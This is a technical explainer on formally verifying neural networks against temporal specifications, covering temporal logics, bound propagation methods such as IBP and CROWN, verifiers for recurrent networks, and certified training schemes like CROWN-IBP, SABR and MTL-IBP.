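# Training neural networks to be verifiable against temporal specifications

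## Proving what a network does over time

A temporal specification is a precise statement about how a system behaves over a sequence of steps. For example, a robot must return to its charger within a set time, or a text generator must always stop. When a neural network runs the system, its designers may want a proof that the statement holds in every situation within a stated range. They often cannot get one for a network trained in the ordinary way, even when the statement is true. Certified training, also called verified training, uses a loss computed from bounds on the worst case, so that the statement is easier to prove afterwards with a verifier (a program that tries to prove properties of networks).

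A September 2019 DeepMind paper by Dathathri and eight co-authors posed the problem as "verifiable consistency with temporal specifications", meaning that the network must satisfy the specifications and it must be possible to prove that it does.

### Testing and proof

Testing a network checks its outputs on sample inputs, while a proof covers the whole input set, meaning every input or starting state for which the property has to hold. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes such properties as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The property is true if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but leads to an output that violates the postcondition.

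The book's smallest example is a function that adds 1 to its input x, with no network involved. The precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The inputs −5, −1 and 0 all pass, but the property is false because x = 0.1 gives 1.1. A thousand random samples between −1,000 and 0.1 would have only about a one in ten chance of including an input that fails. Real input sets are far larger. Albarghouthi also considers an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each of which may become brighter or darker by up to 0.1. Even if every pixel took only its two extreme values, there would be 2^784 images to try, a number with 237 digits.

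Falsification is a more directed form of testing, in which a program searches for failures, often by following the network's gradients towards worse outputs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that it works well for finding bugs, but failing to find any doesn't guarantee that there are none. Model checking, an older method that chip designers use routinely, does provide guarantees. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, define it as determining whether every execution of a system satisfies a temporal formula. If an execution violates the formula, the model checker can return its trace, the sequence of states or outputs from that run.

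No proof can cover everything one wants from a network. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anybody who could would probably not need the network. People can write down narrower requirements, such as a deadline or a forbidden region. Albarghouthi argues that choosing the right requirements is harder than checking them.

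### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, also settles every question of the kind it handles.

A sound verifier usually computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from the input set. If this whole enclosure is safe, so are the real outputs. If part of it is unsafe, the result is inconclusive, because that part may not contain any real outputs. A complete verifier then continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, typically by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each separately, a method known as branch-and-bound. The French tool PyRAT uses enclosures and splitting of this kind. According to its developers' entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it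 is complete for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two entries in the next year's contest that fall short of completeness or soundness. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries to bound the output without any splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither works. It is sound but incomplete. SobolBox samples the network, optimises towards its most extreme outputs, and reports the property as proved if the extremes it finds are safe. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, because the search may have missed a worse output. The scoring penalises wrong answers far more than missing ones: a correct proof or a valid counterexample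 earns ten points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Soundness in this sense is a property of an algorithm, and the program that implements it can still have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, and its author blamed part of its poor result on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. These counts are a poor measure of false proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the true answer and catch a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

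Two benchmarks address that blind spot. *SoundnessBench* contains problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, so any tool that claims a proof for one of them is wrong. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead uses problems whose properties are true by construction, and it revealed an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers. Tolerance matters because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run on rounded numbers. A published proof is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than a test, but it still depends on the verifier's code being correct and on the assumption of exact arithmetic.

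### Always, eventually, until

A precondition and a postcondition describe a single call to a network. Rules about time need more vocabulary, such as that of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Manganaris and colleagues attribute to Pnueli in 1977. An LTL formula starts with simple statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "the robot is at the charger". It combines them using "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators that apply across the states of the trace.

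Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, extends LTL to measured quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "speed is at most 2", and its temporal operators apply over specified time intervals. The original logic uses continuous time, but networks mostly run in discrete steps, so the discrete-time version in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) is more useful here.

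| Operator | Written | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p holds at step t+1 |
| eventually | F p | p holds at some step from t on |
| always | G p | p holds at every step from t on |
| until | p U q | q holds at some step from t on, and p holds at every step before that |
| eventually, within bounds | F[a,b] p | p holds at some step from t+a to t+b |
| always, within bounds | G[a,b] p | p holds at every step from t+a to t+b |
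| until, within bounds | p U[a,b] q | q holds at some step from t+a to t+b, and p holds from t until then |

In temporal logic, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens, which makes "until" stricter than it sounds. *VERIFY* (Quansah, Rivas and Bonnah), a dataset that pairs formulas with English, includes the rule that if an exterior door opens after 10 p.m., the security lights must come on and stay on until the door is closed, written as G((t > 22:00 and door_open) → (lights_on U not door_open)). If the door jams open and the lights stay on forever, most people would say that the lights did their job, but the formula is false because the door never closes.

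Vague words in a requirement also have to be replaced with numbers. In Bollig's example of a typical controller requirement, whenever a variable x reaches a critical threshold γ, it must fall back below γ "in the near future". Writing this in STL as G(x ≥ γ → F[0,k] x < γ) requires someone to choose the time bound k.

The charging robot works the same way. Write p for the robot's position, c for the charger's position and r for the distance at which the robot can dock. The basic fact "charge" is then the inequality r − |p − c| ≥ 0, and the rule that the robot must reach its charger within every k steps is

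**G F[0,k] charge**

For every step t, the robot must be at the charger at some step from t to t+k. The rule fails exactly when the robot spends k+1 steps in a row away from the charger. With k = 10, two visits may be 11 steps apart. A designer who wants them at most 10 apart has to write F[1,10] instead, and formal notation at least makes it possible to see when the wrong bound was used.

Small changes to the formula give very different rules. Without the time bound, G F charge requires only that the robot keep returning to the charger. A robot that returns after ten steps, then after a hundred, then after a thousand would satisfy it, even if its battery went flat between visits. Swapping the operators gives F G charge, which requires the robot to eventually park at the charger and never leave. STL also assigns each trace a number, the satisfaction margin, which is positive when the trace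 satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. This number makes training possible.

### Reading, producing and acting

Time can enter a network's work in three places, and the proof looks different in each.

Some networks take a sequence as input and return one answer. For example, a classifier labels a film review positive or negative, and a network from Collins Aerospace estimates how long an aircraft part will last from sensor measurements over a window of time steps. The input set contains sequences, and the property concerns a single output. It might require a review's label to stay the same when "enjoyable" replaces "delightful". Many such networks are recurrent, which means they apply the same operation at each step and carry a memory forward. Albarghouthi handles them by unrolling the loop into one deep, loop-free network with a copy of the operation for every step, such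 as each word of a sentence.

Other networks produce a sequence, so the formula applies to the network's own outputs. For example, F[0,n] end means that a text generator stops within n tokens. Albarghouthi imagines a network that tracks footballers on video and should never place Ronaldo on the right side of the pitch in one frame and on the left in the next, which can be written as G(right → X not left). In a text generator, each output becomes part of the next input, so any uncertainty about an early token affects all the later ones.

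A controller acts in a loop with its environment. At step t, the network π receives the state s(t) and chooses an action a(t) = π(s(t)). The environment then moves to s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). The charging rule concerns the robot's states, so a verifier needs f as well as the network, and a proof about the loop is only as good as its model of the environment. A proof about the controller alone may not show that the robot obeys the charging rule. For example, one of Albarghouthi's properties is that a robot with an obstacle on its right must not choose to move right. A controller that always moves left satisfies this property in every state but might never charge. Engineers call a check of the network by itself open-loop and a check of the whole cycle closed-loop. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, does both. Its developers' example of a closed-loop check is a car that must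 keep a safe distance over some time horizon.

### A fixed horizon, or for ever

If the charging rule only has to hold for 100 steps, it reduces to a finite list of checks. With k = 10, 91 windows of 11 steps fit inside the horizon, and the rule holds if the robot visits the charger at least once in every window. A verifier can unroll the loop into 100 copies of the controller and the environment and treat the result as one large network with a precondition on the starting state, which is the kind of problem verifiers already handle. However, this network is very deep, and the proof covers nothing from step 101 on. Hardware engineers have long accepted a similar trade-off in bounded model checking, which *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* describes as scaling well but exploring only to a finite depth.

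However long the horizon, a bounded check covers only a finite number of steps. Proving a safety property (something bad never happens) for unlimited time requires an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The verifier checks that the set contains every starting state and no bad state, and that every step from a state in the set leads to a state in the set. These checks are enough, though the verifier looks only one step ahead. Proving a liveness property (something good eventually happens) requires a ranking function, a measure of progress that keeps falling until the good thing happens and cannot fall for ever.

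The deadline in the charging rule makes it a safety property rather than a liveness property, even though the rule contains "eventually". Add to the robot's state a counter of how many steps in a row it has spent away from the charger, and the rule becomes "the counter never exceeds k", which an invariant can establish. Finding the invariant is the hard part. The 2026 competition included nine small control tasks, with two to six state variables each, in which the tools had to check a candidate invariant that was itself a neural network. Recurrent networks that read inputs of any length are even harder to verify, since some basic questions about them are undecidable.

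### True but out of reach

A network can satisfy a property on every input in the input set even when no available verifier can prove it. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that takes a network and a property and deliberately builds a second network that computes the same function but on which the property is harder to verify. The property therefore holds for both networks or for neither, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

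ReluSplitter rewrites the network so that stable ReLU neurons become unstable. A verifier can treat a stable neuron as a straight line because its input stays on one side of zero across the whole input set. An unstable neuron's input can take either sign, so the verifier must either approximate the neuron or split the problem into two cases. Splitting on thirty neurons can produce up to 2^30 cases, about a billion.

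The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the network's weights, not only on the function it computes. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs on samples. Its loss does not favour stable neurons, so among networks that behave equally well, it does not favour those a verifier can handle. Size alone can also make verification difficult. The best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Unrolling a controller of that size over 100 steps gives 30,000 neurons, not counting the environment.

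Certified training adds the missing preference to the loss, which helps but does not make verification easy. The 2026 competition drew one benchmark from six image classifiers that had undergone certified training, each of which processes a single image with no time steps. α,β-CROWN tried 10,000 properties on each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and left 2,994 of the 60,000 unsettled, including 14.33% of those for one network.

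## How bounds pass through a network and from one step to the next

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of the common ways to enclose all of a network's possible outputs. It replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit and carries both limits forward, layer by layer. The limits for one layer form a box, a set with one interval for each coordinate. Interval arithmetic predates computer science, and Albarghouthi notes that scientists routinely use it to track how measurement errors accumulate.

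### Pushing a box through a layer

A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. Describe the input box by its centre m and its radius r, which holds half the width of each interval. Every input in the box is then m + d, where the deviation d_j in coordinate j lies between −r_j and r_j, and the output is Wm + b + Wd. The i-th entry of Wd is the sum of the terms W_ij d_j. It is largest when every d_j sits at the end of its range that has the same sign as W_ij, which makes the sum |W_i1| r_1 + |W_i2| r_2 and so on. The output box is therefore

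**new centre = Wm + b, new radius = |W|r**

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. For example, take 3x − 2y with x in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30]. The centre is 3 × 7.5 − 2 × 25 = −27.5 and the radius is 3 × 2.5 + 2 × 5 = 17.5, so the result lies in [−45, −10].

Activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so IBP applies them to the two endpoints. An input in [l, u] gives an output in [σ(l), σ(u)].

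Some recurrent networks also multiply values together. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), for example, multiplies a stored number by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the number to keep. To bound a product of two intervals, IBP multiplies each end of one by each end of the other and takes the smallest and largest of the four results. If the gate lies in [0.4, 0.9] and the stored number in [−2, 1], the four products are −0.8, 0.4, −1.8 and 0.9, so the kept amount lies in [−1.8, 0.9].

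Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, estimate that propagating interval bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, since each linear layer needs one matrix multiplication for the centre and one for the radius. This is little enough computation to repeat at every step of certified training.

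### What a box leaves out

For a single linear layer, the interval for each output is exact. IBP loses information because it stores the intervals separately, with no record of how the values depend on one another. Consider a tiny network with one input x in [−1, 1] and the output

**y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)**

This is the absolute value of x, so y lies in [0, 1]. IBP bounds each term by [0, 1] and adds the intervals to get [0, 2]. The upper limit of 2 would require x to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

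The same thing can happen at the end of a classifier, where the property is that one score stays above another. Suppose the scores are h + 0.5 and h, where h is a hidden value in [0, 1]. Bounding each score separately gives the intervals [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], which overlap and so can't prove the property, although the first score is always higher by exactly 0.5. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss of precision by merging the last linear layer with the property and bounding the difference directly.

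Splitting the input set is a more general remedy. In the example above, IBP cannot prove that y ≤ 1.5, because its upper limit is 2. It can if we split the input set at x = 0. On [0, 1], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is exactly 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], the first term is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every input, so y ≤ 1.5 holds on the whole set.

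Branch-and-bound repeats this, setting aside each part where the bound proves the property and splitting the rest. The verifier also runs the network on individual inputs to look for a counterexample. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, splitting would never prove it, but running the network on x = 1 would refute it by giving y = 1.

Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs. An image has too many, so verifiers usually split on unstable neurons instead, with one case for each sign of the neuron's input. Once every unstable ReLU has been split, the network is linear on each piece, and a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear terms) can decide whether the property holds there. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Each split can double the number of pieces, so tighter bounds save a lot of computation by letting the verifier stop splitting a piece sooner.

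### Lines instead of boxes

A linear relaxation encloses an activation between two straight lines rather than two constants. Suppose an unstable ReLU has an input z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

**ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)**

The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

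In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. With α = 1, the lower bounds are x and −x, which add up to 0, so y ≥ 0. The relaxation finds the exact range [0, 1] without splitting because each bound keeps its x term.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built a method called CROWN on this idea. To find an upper bound, CROWN starts at the output, which is a linear function of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is a linear function of those neurons' inputs, which are themselves linear functions of the previous layer, so CROWN multiplies by the weights and repeats the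 replacement. When it reaches the input, it has a single linear function, c·x + k, that is never below the true output in the input set. The maximum of this function over a box with centre m and radius r is c·m + |c|·r + k. To find a lower bound, CROWN follows the same steps with the upper and lower lines swapped and takes the minimum.

CROWN sets the lower slope α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues report that this choice raised the provably safe perturbation size by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that kept the upper and lower lines parallel.

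But the smallest area does not always give the best final bound. Widen the example to x in [−1, 3], where the true range of y is [0, 3] and IBP gives [0, 4]. CROWN finds the correct upper limit of 3. For the lower limit, it sets α = 1 for ReLU(x) and α = 0 for ReLU(−x), which gives y ≥ x and therefore only y ≥ −1, worse than IBP's limit of 0. If the two slopes were equal, x would cancel and the limit would be 0. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for better slopes by gradient descent on the final bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α-CROWN underlies α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the two annual verification competitions before the paper.

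This precision requires much more computation. The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so CROWN needs good limits for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output, and each layer requires its own backward pass through all the layers before it. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that the computation grows in proportion to m²n³, while IBP's two matrix-vector products per layer take about mn² operations in total. With ten layers of 100 neurons, CROWN needs roughly a thousand times more arithmetic. It is still feasible for networks of moderate size, and has bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

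Verifiers combine the two methods to save time. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, runs IBP first, then uses backward passes only for layers where IBP leaves some neurons unstable. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, takes l and u straight from IBP and makes only one backward pass, from the output.

### From one step to the next

A simple recurrent network updates its hidden state by the rule h_t = σ(Wh_{t−1} + Vx_t + b), where x_t is the input at step t. Unrolling it over T steps gives a network with T layers, and every method described so far applies to this unrolled network.

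IBP computes each box from the previous one alone, so each step takes the same amount of computation and the total grows in proportion to the horizon T. CROWN's computation grows with the square of the number of layers, which is proportional to T. Going from 10 steps to 100 therefore multiplies IBP's computation by 10 and CROWN's by 100.

Looseness can grow much faster than cost. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, distinguish the precision that IBP loses within one step from the loss that compounds across steps. They illustrate compounding with a two-dimensional recurrence that has no activation function at all:

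**h_t = U h_{t−1} + b x_t, with U = 0.6 [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] and b = (1/2, 1/2)**

The state starts at zero, and each input x_t can take any value in [−e, e]. The matrix U rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, about 0.85. Each input adds a vector of length at most e/√2, about 0.71e. However long the system runs, the length of the state therefore never exceeds 0.71e × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …), which is about 4.7e.

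IBP gives a very different answer. Its radius follows the rule r_t = |U| r_{t−1} + |b| e. Every entry of |U| is 0.6, so if both coordinates have radius r, the next radius is 0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5e = 1.2r + 0.5e. Starting from zero, this gives

**r_t = 2.5e (1.2^t − 1)**

The box grows by about 20% per step while the real system contracts. The table compares the box with the tightest interval for the first coordinate, which can be computed exactly because the recurrence is linear.

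| Step | IBP radius | True radius of the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5e | 0.5e |
| 2 | 1.1e | 1.1e |
| 5 | 3.7e | 1.7e |
| 10 | 13.0e | 2.5e |
| 20 | 93.3e | 2.9e |
| 50 | about 22,700e | 3.0e |

This is the wrapping effect, which Xie and Alanwar trace to work by Moore in 1966. A square rotated by 45 degrees needs an upright square √2 times as wide to enclose it. The recurrence shrinks the square to 0.85 of its width and the enclosure widens it by a factor of 1.41, so the square grows by a factor of about 1.2. At the next step, IBP rotates the larger square, including the corners that the enclosure added, and encloses it again.

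An input from one step earlier affects the current state through Ub, which is (0.6, 0) because its contributions to the second coordinate cancel. IBP instead computes |U||b|, which is (0.6, 0.6). Its error comes from taking absolute values at every step, before the contributions can cancel. CROWN multiplies the matrices first and takes absolute values only once, at the input, so it is exact on this recurrence at every horizon, but its backward pass gets longer with each step.

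Splitting inputs is a poor remedy here. With 20 inputs, halving each input's range would create 2^20 pieces, about a million, and the box for each piece would still have a radius of 47e at step 20.

Activations such as tanh keep a network's values within fixed limits, which stops its boxes from growing forever, but the boxes can still become too wide to be useful. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units whose true states stay within a region proportional to e, but whose IBP box widens over time to at least 0.94 for any e above zero. A smaller e delays this only slightly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/e. Recurrent layers avoid wrapping if their coordinates evolve separately, each with a nonnegative multiplier.

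### Verifiers for recurrent networks

CROWN's lines handle activations that take a single input, but an LSTM also multiplies pairs of values. At each step it computes a new memory c and a new hidden state h:

**c_t = f·c_{t−1} + i·g, h_t = o·tanh(c_t)**

Here f, i and o are gates, each a sigmoid of the current input and the previous hidden state, and g is a tanh of the same quantities. Each product is a curved surface over two variables, so a linear relaxation must enclose it between two planes. Horizontal planes at the product's highest and lowest values would be sound but, like IBP, would discard its dependence on both variables.

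*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method with guarantees for LSTMs and similar networks. The method uses gradient descent to search for tilted planes that stay above or below the surface. It then carries linear bounds backwards through the unrolled network, as CROWN does. A binary search finds the largest perturbation radius for which the correct class provably keeps the highest score.

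Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN on networks that read images of handwritten digits as sequences of 4, 7 or 14 frames. They compared the provable radius with the size of the perturbation that an attack needed to change the answer. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, where the perturbation could change each pixel by up to the radius, the averages were:

| Steps | Provable radius | Attack succeeded at | Ratio |
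|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true safe radius lies between the two columns, so loose bounds do not account for the whole gap. A stronger attack might have succeeded with smaller changes. Each row also comes from a separately trained network. Still, the provable radius halved between 4 and 14 steps while the attack needed a larger perturbation, as one would expect if relaxation errors accumulate. Computing bounds for 1,000 samples on a server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for those with 14.

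*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Prover, a verifier that avoids the slow search for planes. To find a lower plane, Prover samples points on the surface and uses a linear program to fit a plane as closely as possible beneath them. The plane might still cross the surface between samples, so Prover calculates the furthest it rises above the surface and lowers it by that amount. This maximum must occur at the edge of the region or where the derivatives of the gap between plane and surface are zero. Prover finds upper planes in the same way, from above.

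Ryou and colleagues also show that the tightest planes may not suffice. In their example, a single LSTM cell has an input in [−1.2, 1.2], and the property is that its second output stays above its first. Planes that leave the smallest possible gap at each product give a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference between the outputs, so the proof fails. Prover instead combines several sound planes for each product and adjusts the combination by gradient descent to raise this bound. The new bound is above zero, which proves the property. α-CROWN adjusts its slopes for the same reason.

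Prover also handled a more realistic task, verifying LSTMs that classify spoken words. The input set contains altered sound recordings, which software converts into frequency measurements before the LSTM receives them. This conversion involves squares and logarithms, so Ryou and colleagues also had to derive relaxations for those operations. Du and colleagues published another verifier of this generation, Cert-RNN, in 2021. Xie and Alanwar point out that Cert-RNN, POPQORN and Prover all work on sequences of a given length, so the computation they need grows with that length.

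*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) adds selective splitting to POPQORN's bounds. If the bounds alone fail to prove the property, the method ranks each neuron, at each step where its input range crosses zero, by an estimate of how much its value contributes to the score of the correct class. It then splits the top five in order of time and recomputes the bounds for all later steps after each split, since an early split can tighten them.

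Lin and Hong give a hypothetical case in which the correct class is guaranteed to score at least 0.18, but a rival might reach 0.21. Splitting one neuron at the first step gives two branches. In one, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and rivals at most 0.19; in the other, it scores at least 0.27 and rivals at most 0.17. The proof succeeds on both branches, so it covers the whole input set.

They took 50 samples for each network, raised the perturbation radius in increments of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed, and counted how many samples splitting could recover at that radius. For ReLU networks with 64 hidden units that read small colour images as sequences, splitting recovered 32 of 50 samples at 8 steps and 12 of 50 at 32 steps. For networks of the same size that read pen strokes, it recovered 10 of 50 at 30 steps and 3 of 50 at 45. Recovery also fell with sequence length for small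 LSTMs with 8 hidden units, from 38 of 49 failures at 2 steps to 15 of 50 at 7.

These gains are smaller than the counts may suggest. When POPQORN had already succeeded at the previous radius, a recovered sample shows an improvement of only 0.001, because the experiment did not measure how much farther splitting could extend the radius. Refinement always took longer than using the original bounds alone. Lin and Hong attribute the decline on longer sequences to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the accumulated error as the number of steps grows.

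## Training on a guaranteed worst case

Ordinary training chooses weights θ that give a low average loss on the training inputs. To make a property hold across whole input sets, training should instead reduce the worst loss in each set:

**minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over the input set around x**

Here f is the network, y is the correct answer for x, and L is the loss. In image classification, the setting for nearly all of this research, the input set is usually a box that lets each pixel change by up to a radius ε. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so training has to use an estimate.

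### Estimates from below and above

Adversarial training gives a lower bound on the worst loss. An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the box, takes repeated steps that raise the loss, and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it. The network then trains on the worst point PGD found, which may not be the worst in the box. Gowal and colleagues attacked a small digit classifier with 200 PGD steps and ten restarts, and the classifier still correctly labelled the resulting image as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same input set found an image that the classifier labelled as a two.

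Certified training estimates the worst loss from above. For each rival class i, let the margin m_i be the correct class's score minus the rival's score. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these margins:

**L = ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)**

The loss falls whenever a margin rises, so replacing each margin with a proven lower bound gives a certified loss, L_ver, that is at least as high as the loss for any input in the set.

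Suppose a classifier with three classes has margins of 2 and 3 on the original image, for a loss of 0.17. PGD finds a point where the margins are 1.5 and 1, which raises the loss to 0.46. IBP proves only that the margins never fall below 0.5 and −1, so L_ver is 1.46. The true worst loss is between 0.46 and 1.46. An L_ver below ln 2, about 0.69, would prove robustness for this image, because every exponential would then be less than 1 and every lower bound positive.

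### One step of IBP training

At each training step, Gowal and colleagues run a batch of inputs through the network in the ordinary way to get L_clean, the loss on unperturbed inputs. They also put a box of radius ε around each input, carry its centre and radius through the layers, and compute L_ver from the resulting margins. The training loss mixes the two:

**κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_ver**

The bounds consist of multiplications, additions, absolute values and ReLUs, so the network can be trained on them with backpropagation and an optimiser as usual. For a small digit classifier on one GPU, a pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. An earlier certified method based on linear relaxations took two minutes.

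A single linear layer shows how L_ver affects the weights. Suppose the margin is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and each input x_j can move by up to ε from its original value c_j. The margin's lower bound is then the sum of w_j c_j − |w_j|ε over all inputs. A positive weight raises this bound if c_j is larger than ε, but any nonzero weight lowers it if c_j lies between −ε and ε. In the second case, L_ver pushes the weight towards zero even when the input is useful on clean data. In a deep network, loose bounds widen the intervals further, so training also suppresses features that could have survived the real perturbation. Researchers call this over-regularisation.

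Starting at the full radius makes the problem much worse. The bounds of an untrained network are extremely wide, and the easiest way to narrow them is to shrink the weights until the network ignores its input. Training often diverges or gets stuck at a useless solution. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where L_ver equals L_clean, and slowly raise ε to the target. They also lower κ from 1 to 1/2. Their experiments showed that the radius schedule was necessary. The final training radius can be larger than the radius used in the proof. For proofs at 0.1 on handwritten digits, they got their best results by training at 0.2.

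During training, the network adapts so that IBP's bounds become tight. On digits with ε = 0.3, IBP alone gave a verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) of 8.21%, and a far slower solver reduced this only to 8.05%.

### Shortening the schedule

Early IBP training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 3,200 epochs, or passes through the training data. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributed these long schedules to exploding bounds and dead neurons.

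Shi and colleagues calculated how much the average interval widens from one layer to the next in an untrained network. The factor is n/2 times the average size of a weight, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. IBP adds up n widths, each multiplied by the size of a weight, and ReLU then halves the width on average. With the widely used Xavier initialisation, the factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. They instead draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1.

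Dead neurons are a side effect of the loss. If a ReLU's input stays below zero throughout the box, its output is always 0 and its interval has no width. IBP training therefore tends to switch neurons off, and a network with too many dead neurons classifies poorly. To counter this, Shi and colleagues apply batch normalisation after every layer, which re-centres and rescales the layer's values. While the radius ε grows, they also penalise intervals that become much wider than the input box, as well as imbalances between active and inactive neurons. These penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target.

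With these changes, training for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 gave a lower verified error than earlier IBP and CROWN-IBP runs of 2,000 epochs or more. The changes depend on each other. In networks that already had batch normalisation throughout, the new initialisation alone raised the average verified error from 67.0% to 67.6%, but adding the penalties lowered it to 65.6%.

### CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

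Tighter bounds can also steady the early stages of training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, train with CROWN-IBP, the single-pass variant of CROWN. They mix its lower bound on each margin with the one from IBP:

**(1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP**

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains sound. In most of their experiments, β falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows, so training ends on IBP alone. They switched because linear relaxations seemed to over-regularise at large radii. When they trained a small digit classifier with an older linear method, its second-layer weights began to shrink at around ε = 0.2, and the verified error rose. At a small radius on CIFAR-10, they kept β at 1 throughout.

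SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) reduces over-regularisation by bounding only part of the input set. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) first run PGD to find a point with high loss. They then place a box of radius λε as close to that point as possible without leaving the input set, and compute the loss from IBP bounds on this box. For example, if a pixel has value 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the box has radius 0.04. If the attack moves the pixel to 0.6, the box's centre can be no higher than 0.56, so the box covers 0.52 to 0.60 and the loss leaves out values from 0.40 to 0.52.

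Shrinking a box can reduce looseness more than proportionally. In trained networks, most ReLU inputs are negative. A narrow interval around a negative input often stays entirely below zero, so the ReLU reduces it to a single point at zero, while a wide interval crosses zero and the ReLU keeps the positive part. Müller and colleagues prove that when negative inputs are more common, the average output width grows superlinearly with the input width.

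MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, is simpler. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keep the full input set and average the two estimates of the worst loss:

**a·L_ver + (1 − a)·L_adv**

L_adv is the loss at the point an attack finds, and a stays constant during training. Setting a = 0 gives adversarial training, and a = 1 gives training on L_ver alone. Raising λ from 0 to 1 takes SABR across the same range. De Palma and colleagues found that closer estimates of the true worst-case loss did not always produce better networks.

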